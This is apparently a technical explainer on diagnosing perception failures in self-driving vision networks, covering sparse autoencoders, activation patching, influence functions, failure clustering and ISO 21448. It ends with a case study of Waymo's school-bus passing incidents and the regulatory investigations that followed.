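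Network Dissection matches a single unit to a concept. The software marks the areas of many images where the unit is most active and compares them with areas that people have given labels such as "wheel", "door" or "grass". Suppose the unit's areas cover 200 pixels, the wheels cover 300, and they share 150, so together they cover 350. The intersection over union is 150/350, or 0.43, which would be a good reason to call the unit a wheel unit. If it is strongly active on a scooter that the network labelled "bicycle", the wheels may have contributed to that label.

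The method can find only concepts that people have labelled. It also assumes that each unit corresponds to one concept, although *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* notes that a single unit often represents several. Activation of a wheel unit that also responds to round road signs would be poor evidence of a wheel. A network can also spread one concept over many units, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out.

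### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these mixed concepts without a list made in advance. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large set, then reconstructs the original from them:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and keeps most values of $z$ at zero, either by penalising their size or by allowing only a fixed number to be nonzero. Engineers hope that each active feature will then have one meaning, such as "spoked wheel" or "padded seat".

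In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder turned the 768 values for each patch of an aircraft photograph into 8,192 possible features. Researchers usually report how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction misses, as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

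Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) explains that a value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means one no better than always predicting the average. The aircraft autoencoder explained 0.9978 of the variance, leaving 0.0022 unexplained. The best autoencoder in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) explained 0.809 of the variance for DINOv2, a general image model, leaving 0.191 unexplained.

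These figures are not directly comparable, partly because studies scale the activations differently. An autoencoder can also score well despite large errors. If 95% of the variance lies in one direction, and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly but leaves 2% of the total variance unexplained, it misses 40% (0.02/0.05) of the variance in the other directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. The missing part could include the features that distinguish a scooter from a bicycle.

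Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. In the most affected language models, about 47 of the 50 most important features on average had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred. An engineer who finds a "padded seat" feature should therefore retrain the autoencoder and check that the feature recurs.

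A more direct way to test a reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activations and measure how well the network still works. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) did this with a related method on CLIP's image encoder. When the reconstruction replaced only the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy stayed almost the same or rose slightly. When it replaced the tokens for individual patches, accuracy depended on which layers were replaced. The patch result is more relevant to a detector, which has to locate objects.

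Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail when a feature does not correspond to one place in the image. For example, a feature that seems to mean "wheel" might depend on the whole street. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such names as hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the features.

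#### Inside a driving planner

The closest example to driving is a study of a planner rather than an object detector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on a small end-to-end model that chooses a path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. Groups of features that tended to be active together matched the route instruction (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy, but this is not evidence about vision because the instruction was one of the model's inputs. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

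They then used an image editor to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They also strengthened each of those features by hand and measured how much more the planner braked. If a feature represents "pedestrian ahead" and the planner uses it, adding a pedestrian should strengthen the feature, and strengthening the feature should increase braking. The two effects agreed in direction 61% of the time, where chance would give about 50%, and their correlation was only 0.172. Some of the disagreement may come from bad edits, such as one that added a stop sign but deleted parked cars. Still, many features that responded to a hazard evidently had little reliable effect on braking.

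### Information the network does not use

The main objection to probes and labelled features is that a network can contain information that does not affect its output. A probe is trained to find whatever is useful for its own task. If a probe finds evidence of a person in the activations of a detector that classified the object as a bicycle, the detector's later layers may never have used that information.

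A probe can find information in activations that don't affect the network's answer, and it can miss activations that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrated both in a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles on a blank background. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects gave the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but replacing the activations of a single object could change the answer from 1 to 2.

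Researchers can test whether a network uses a probe's direction by adding that direction to the activations and running the rest of the network, a method called steering. When Theodoridis and colleagues added the "no pedestrian" direction to models describing an image, the pedestrian disappeared from the description in 94% to 100% of usable cases. But in DriveFusionQA, the model trained for driving, steering with the direction for the number of pedestrians worked in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes detected the count well. The researchers suspect that the extra training weakened the link between the count and the output, but they did not search thoroughly for the best way to steer the model. They also counted a case as a success if any of several steering strengths worked, so the high figures somewhat overstate how reliably steering works.

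### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the activations in one run with activations that the same network produced in another. There seems to be no published study that applies it to a vehicle's object detector, but the procedure would be the same as in other image models. For the person pushing a bicycle, it has four steps:

1. Find a matched success, a very similar scene in which the detector labelled the person correctly. Another frame of the same recording may do if the label changed from frame to frame.
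2. Run the network on both scenes and save the activations.
3. Run the failed scene again, but at one layer replace the activations for the person with those from the success.
4. Let the later layers continue from there and measure the logits.

Suppose the pedestrian logit minus the bicycle logit is −2 in the failed run, +3 in the success and +1 after patching. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

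$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{failed}}}{\Delta_{\text{success}} - \Delta_{\text{failed}}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.6$$

or 60%. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of measure. The label changes to "pedestrian" here because the difference is now above zero. A patch that restored 35% would give −0.25 and leave the label wrong, even though it clearly had an effect, so engineers should report the logits as well as the label.

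The result shows that the patched activations affect the label, which a probe cannot show. The fault may still have begun earlier, because each layer also passes on what earlier layers computed. Patching everything that covers the person at the first layer is almost the same as pasting the other person into the image, so it may restore 100% of the difference without explaining the error. A result is more informative when patching a small part of one layer restores most of the difference.

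Finding that part can take a long time. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains that every layer and position needs its own run. A network with 20 layers and 40,000 positions per layer would need 800,000 runs, which would take more than two hours at 10 milliseconds per run. An engineer would normally start by patching the whole object at each layer, which takes 20 runs, and then divide the object into smaller parts only at layers where the effect is large.

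#### Poor matches

If the successful scene comes from a different street, the patch may carry over the lighting, the background and the person's distance along with whatever corrected the label. Researchers reduce this problem by constructing pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits a single object, attribute or relation in an image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image identical and changes only the question. That method can't be used on a detector that takes no questions. For the person with the bicycle, an engineer could erase the bicycle from the recording and use the run on the edited version as the successful one, provided that the erased area looks natural.

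Engineers can also check the result by patching in both directions. If activations from the successful run correct the failed run, activations from the failed run should also damage the successful one. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of a language model, patches in both directions and adds two controls that would also work for a detector. One tests whether any change at all would alter the result. The other patches in activations from an unrelated correct run to test whether any correct example has the same effect. If the features of a random pedestrian from another city also restore 60%, the original patch has shown only that pedestrian features raise the pedestrian logit.

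#### Redundant pathways

Patching one component can miss a cause because the same information may reach the output by another route. Covering an object in only one sensor's data can miss a cause for the same reason.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched activations in nine vision-language models using pairs of images such as a blue banana and a yellow one. In most of the models, patching only the image tokens had nearly the full effect of patching every token, but in Qwen2-VL it had 70% of that effect. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers in any model, so most of the remaining effect in Qwen2-VL appeared only when the researchers patched both kinds of token together. An engineer who finds no effect from patching a component alone should therefore try patching it together with others before ruling it out.

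Patching may restore only part of the original output. In one test of Huang and Chang's counting network, the original image had three objects and the altered image had one. Patching activations from the original into the run on the altered image raised the count from one to two, but never to three, even when the researchers patched two objects at once.

#### States the network would never produce

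After a patch, some activations come from one scene and the rest from another. The later layers may never have received such a combination in training, so their response to it may reveal little about how they normally work. Covering part of an image with a grey square causes the same problem, but nobody can judge by eye whether a patched set of activations is natural.

Delisle and Tan probably found an effect of this kind when they deleted single features from a reconstruction instead of patching them. The side effects of several features cancelled each other out, so deleting one feature left the others' side effects uncorrected. In four language models, removing only the part of a feature outside the main direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did. The feature had seemed important largely because removing it upset this balance.

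Engineers can check for such effects by measuring how far the later activations in the patched run are from those of ordinary scenes, with the same distance measures a vehicle could use to flag unfamiliar objects. They can also blend the two sets of activations gradually. The result is easier to trust if the logit difference climbs steadily from −2 to +1 as the share from the successful run increases than if it stays at −2 and then jumps. Repeating the patch with several different matches also helps, because an artificial combination is less likely to push the label in the same direction every time.

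## Is the failure a single case or a gap in the training data?

Replay, editing and activation patching each start from one recording. They can show why the system labeled one mobility scooter a "bicycle", but not whether it will mislabel other scooters or whether the training data is responsible. To find out, engineers search the training data for similar objects, estimate which examples influenced the prediction, and look for other failures of the same kind.

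### Searching for similar objects

Engineers can compute a feature vector for the failed scooter and look up the training objects with the closest vectors. The distance to those objects is the same nearest-neighbour distance that a vehicle could use as an alarm. A vector of 256 two-byte values takes 512 bytes, so the vectors of ten million training objects fit in about 5 gigabytes.

The search results depend on which network computes the features. A detector that mistakes scooters for bicycles may compute almost the same features for both, so a search with its own features could return mostly bicycles even if the training set contains hundreds of scooters. A separate pretrained model may distinguish them. With a model like CLIP, an engineer can also search the images using a written description such as "person on a mobility scooter".

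A search that finds no scooters may have missed some, so engineers can check by looking through a random sample of images. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Finding no scooters in 3,000 random images therefore puts the share of images with scooters below about 1 in 1,000, so a collection of a million images could still include nearly 1,000 of them.

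Fleet data, the recordings that a company's vehicles have saved on the road, can show how common the object is. If scooters appear in 1 in 2,000 fleet recordings but only 1 in 50,000 training images, the training set under-represents them. But a vehicle may not have saved a recording if its software confidently mislabelled a scooter and the vehicle passed it safely, so the fleet data can under-represent scooters too.

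### Missing and inconsistent labels

Suppose the search finds 200 scooters in the training set. Labellers called 90 of them "bicycle" and 60 "pedestrian", and left 50 without a box. If the network can't tell these three groups apart, its average loss is lowest when it gives each scooter a confidence of 0.45 for bicycle, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.25 for background, the same proportions as in the labels. The top score would then vary around a value just below a threshold of 0.5, so the scooter would be detected in some frames and missed in others. Adding 1,000 more scooters with the same mixture of labels would not help. Engineers would need to choose one class for scooters and relabel them.

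Engineers can find labelling errors without looking at every image by training a network on part of the data and running it on the rest. If the network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.95 where the recorded label is "bicycle", a person checks the image. This method also flags many correct labels on odd-looking objects. It misses mistakes that labellers made consistently, because the network learns those too. An engineer has to read the labelling instructions to find them.

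### Similar examples and influential ones

A training example can look just like the misclassified scooter and still have had little effect on the label the network gave it. With the usual loss, an example raises the logit of its correct category in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in that category. An example with a confidence of 0.3 has 70 times the effect on that logit of one with a confidence of 0.99 (0.7 against 0.01). A cyclist in the rain that the network misclassifies may therefore matter more than a near-identical scooter that it already classifies correctly.

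*Influence functions* estimate how an output would change if training had given one example slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$z$ is the training example, $L(z)$ is its loss, $\theta$ is the set of weights and $f(x)$ is the output to explain, such as the scooter's bicycle logit. The Hessian $H$ describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. From right to left, the formula takes the gradient of $z$'s loss, uses the inverse Hessian to estimate how far the weights would move before the other examples' losses balanced its effect, and converts that movement into a change in the logit. Removing $z$ from $n$ examples should change the output by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

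The estimate can be poor when the training set is small. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, training values $z$ of 0, 0 and 3, and loss $(\theta - z)^2/2$. The best weight is the average of the values, 1, and $H$ is 1. If the output is the weight itself, the value 3 has an influence of 2, so removing it should lower the weight by 2/3, to 0.33. Retraining on the other two values actually gives 0. The estimate assumes a small change, but this removes a third of the data. With thousands of examples, the difference would be negligible in this model.

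The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. For 100 million weights, $H$ has $10^{16}$ entries, which would take 20 petabytes at two bytes each, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a local minimum of the loss and that retraining would end up nearby, and neither assumption is safe for a large network.

### Gradient tracing and TRAK

Gradient tracing, in a method called TracIn, follows the training run instead of analysing its end point. It uses checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

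$$\text{TracIn}(z, x) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z;\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_k)$$

The learning rate $\eta_k$ sets the size of the training steps around checkpoint $k$, and $L(x)$ is the loss on the misclassified scooter, computed as if "bicycle" were its correct label. A positive score means that training on $z$ made the model more likely to label the scooter "bicycle". Suppose the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1) at an early checkpoint, and (0.1, 0) and (1, 1) at a late one. Their dot products are 3 and 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the score is 0.31, nearly all of it from the early checkpoint. An analysis of the final gradients alone would have given this example a score near zero. However, TracIn doesn't account for later training steps that undid the early effect, and it needs checkpoints that a manufacturer may have deleted.

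TRAK, short for "tracing with the randomly projected after kernel", makes the influence calculation small enough to carry out. It treats the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its weights, and compresses each example's gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. For one network, the score is

$$\tau(z_i, x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

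where $\phi$ is a compressed gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the network's confidence in the correct label of $z_i$. With 2,000 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has 4 million entries instead of $10^{16}$. TRAK averages its result over several separately trained networks, which makes it more stable. It also makes the result less specific to the network that was driving the car.

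#### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers test these scores by predicting the results of real training runs. They might train 100 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each network, they add up the scores of the examples in its half to predict the scooter's logit. They then rank the networks by predicted logit and by actual logit. The correlation between the two rankings is the linear datamodeling score. Even networks trained on the same half differ because of their random starting values, which limits how high the score can go.

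Some newer methods approximate $H$ layer by layer, so that influence functions can handle much larger networks. Other methods fix the order of the examples and all the random numbers, then differentiate through the entire training run. These methods predict the effect of small changes to the data in that particular run, which is closer to what an investigator wants than an average over many possible runs, but they require the manufacturer to be able to repeat its training exactly.

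For a single failure, an engineer can run a test that takes less computation. She retrains the model without the 500 most influential examples, then without the 500 most similar examples, and then without 500 random ones, several times each, starting from the full training set every time. If the bicycle logit falls by 2 in the first case and by 0.3 in the others, the influence scores identified examples that affected the prediction more than the most similar examples did.

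None of these methods can rank an example that isn't in the training set. If the training set contains no scooters, they will still produce a list, probably of bicycles and wheelchairs, and every item on it may be correctly labelled. To test for a gap in the data, engineers have to add correctly labelled scooters, retrain the network, and check whether it recognises scooters it wasn't trained on.

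### Grouping failures

Engineers with hundreds of failures can look for conditions that the failures share. A slice is a subset of the data with a common property, such as "scooters at night", and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model does unusually badly. Domino, a 2022 method cited in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), groups images using a pretrained model that represents images and text with the same set of features, which lets software suggest a description of each group.

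Engineers may still be unable to act on such a description. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues for slices that follow the dimensions of the operational design domain, such as weather or a pedestrian's clothing. Engineers can then use these slices in a safety argument and know what data to collect. But a search along chosen dimensions can't find a problem that lies along a dimension nobody thought to include.

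A search through many slices will also find bad ones by chance. A detector that is right 90% of the time everywhere will still get five or more images wrong, an accuracy of 75% or less, in about 43 of every 1,000 random slices of 20 images. Engineers therefore need to test the detector on new images from a suspicious slice before retraining on it.

#### HUDD

An early method for grouping failures in automotive networks used their internal activations. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, called it HUDD, for "heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of DNNs" (deep neural networks). For each failed image, HUDD uses relevance propagation to compute heatmaps of the network's internal layers, where each value is the credit of one unit for the output. It scales the values and measures the distance between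 every pair of images:

$$d(a, b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bigl(H^a_{ij} - H^b_{ij}\bigr)^2}$$

In a layer with only two units, images with heatmaps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are 0.14 apart, while an image with (0.1, 0.9) is 1.13 from the first and 0.99 from the second. For each layer, the software starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters. It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

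HUDD also helps repair the network by selecting the images closest to the clusters from a pool of new, unlabelled ones. People then have to label only the selected images before the network trains on them.

The tests used six networks, with case studies from IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars. One network estimated where a driver was looking. Its simulated training images rarely showed a head turned so far that one eye was barely visible, so the network could score well on average and still fail in that position. Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error, and that retraining raised accuracy by 30.24 percentage points in the best case. However, classifying a driver's gaze is a much more controlled task than labelling objects in a street.

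#### What followed

The same group later compared HUDD with simpler alternatives in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023). They tested 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms on six tasks, including steering and detecting a child left in a car. They deliberately created failures, for example with poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so they knew in advance how the failures should be grouped.

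The best combination used features from a general pretrained model instead of heatmaps, reduced them to fewer dimensions and clustered them by density. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes. The results held up for causes behind less than 10% of the failures. This combination resembles the group's second method, SAFE, which is unrelated to the unfamiliarity monitor of the same name.

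So the network's failures could be grouped without looking inside it. This makes sense because Attaoui and colleagues use "root cause" to mean a property of the images, such as a bag in a child seat. An engineer can use such a cluster to see under what conditions the network fails, but still has to examine activations to learn how it fails. Made-up lighting faults may also be easier to separate than the failures of a real fleet.

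Later researchers have used clusters to count faults. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, adopts a method that counts each cluster of failed images as one fault. By that measure, a test that finds 40 failures in ten clusters has found more faults than one that finds 300 failures in three. The count depends on the clustering settings, so the paper also includes human inspection of the clusters.

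### From a cluster to a triggering condition

ISO 21448 is the road-safety standard for hazards that arise when no part has broken but the design can't handle a situation. Its term for the circumstances that set off such a failure is *triggering conditions*. A person crossing on a mobility scooter at dusk could be one, and the underlying weakness would be the detector's reliance on wheels and handlebars.

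According to Fahmy and colleagues, the standard's earlier version, ISO/PAS 21448, let engineers set a numerical accuracy target, but meeting it was not enough. Engineers were still liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set. A detector could fail on every scooter and still meet a 99% accuracy target if scooters make up 0.1% of the test set.

A cluster of failures counts as a triggering condition only if the wrong label also leads to dangerous behaviour. Attaoui and colleagues make a similar distinction for perception inside the car. A bag in a child seat may often cause a false alarm, which isn't a hazard, but a system that misjudges a driver's gaze could miss that he isn't watching the road. They also say that engineers can add another sensor, such as radar, if retraining doesn't work.

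### Testing a repair

After retraining, engineers test the network on examples of the same condition that they kept out of training. They have to split the examples by recording rather than by frame, because 30 frames of one scooter are nearly the same picture. Training on 20 of them and testing on the other 10 would mostly measure how well the network had memorized that scooter. The test also needs other scooter models, since in the pose experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, retraining helped much less with new objects from the same categories. If the network labels 100 different scooters without an error, its true error rate on such scooters is probably below 3%.

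Engineers then use ordinary driving data to check whether the repair has damaged anything else. Suppose the old version labels 9,500 of 10,000 cyclists correctly and the new one 9,510. The net gain of 10 could come from correcting 110 errors and introducing 100 new ones. If 60 of the new errors involve cyclists towing child trailers, the repair for scooters has created a new group of failures. Engineers therefore compare the two versions object by object. They also have to run the whole driving system, because changing one component can alter how an old rule in another behaves.

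Rare problems may appear only after release, so companies often update a few vehicles first and watch for repeats. If the old software failed once in 100,000 miles, engineers need 300,000 miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the new rate is lower, and 3 million to be equally confident that it is at least ten times lower. Only miles driven in comparable conditions count, so Sunday driving does not test a fix for misclassified school buses, which rarely run that day.

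### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

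Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. An older feature made the cars avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the new predictions could lead the software to classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on. The repair made the software prioritise staying stopped over clearing the way.

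On this account, the fault was a regression caused by a change to prediction combined with an existing planning rule. Nothing in the recall report suggests that the software mistook the bus for something else, so more training images of school buses would probably not have helped.

NHTSA notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Those miles came before the August release, so they could not have revealed a fault that first appeared in it. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how this version would behave around school buses.

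Waymo noticed a rise in such events in October, decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. All 12 citations were from before the rollout ended.

#### After the repair

The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December and had refused the district's request to stop driving during the hours when children were getting on and off buses (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's figure of 12 doesn't contradict these totals, because it covers only citations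 that the company attributed to one fault in one period.

A remote agent's wrong answer clearly contributed to one later incident. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

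The question suggests that the software had detected a possible school bus, but that its confidence about the bus or its lights was too low for it to proceed without help. That could be a perception problem, but the NTSB hasn't published the software's labels or confidence scores. The system was designed to ask a person, and that person gave the wrong answer. If the car moved because of that answer, November's repair could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the car from moving.

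Waymo said it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Engineers would want such data if the cars sometimes misread a bus's signals, though they might also collect it to rule that out.

#### The November 2026 query

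In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026.

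The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the repair covers nearly a year. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the repair and 15 in the eight school months after it, 60% would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to under 2. The real numbers aren't public, because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

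Waymo's reply is just as hard to assess. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody catches it. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. He estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses was about ten times worse than that of human drivers. After the November update, Waymo said its cars did better than people, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The two claims may partly concern different periods, and there isn't enough public data to check either.

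To judge the repair, investigators would need to sort the later incidents by cause and divide the number in each group by the number of school buses the cars encountered. If cars still moved off because their software classified them as being in the way, the repair failed. If the software misread the lights, engineers would need new training data and another round of tests. If remote agents gave wrong answers, they would need better images, better training or better rules about when they can overrule a car that has already stopped.
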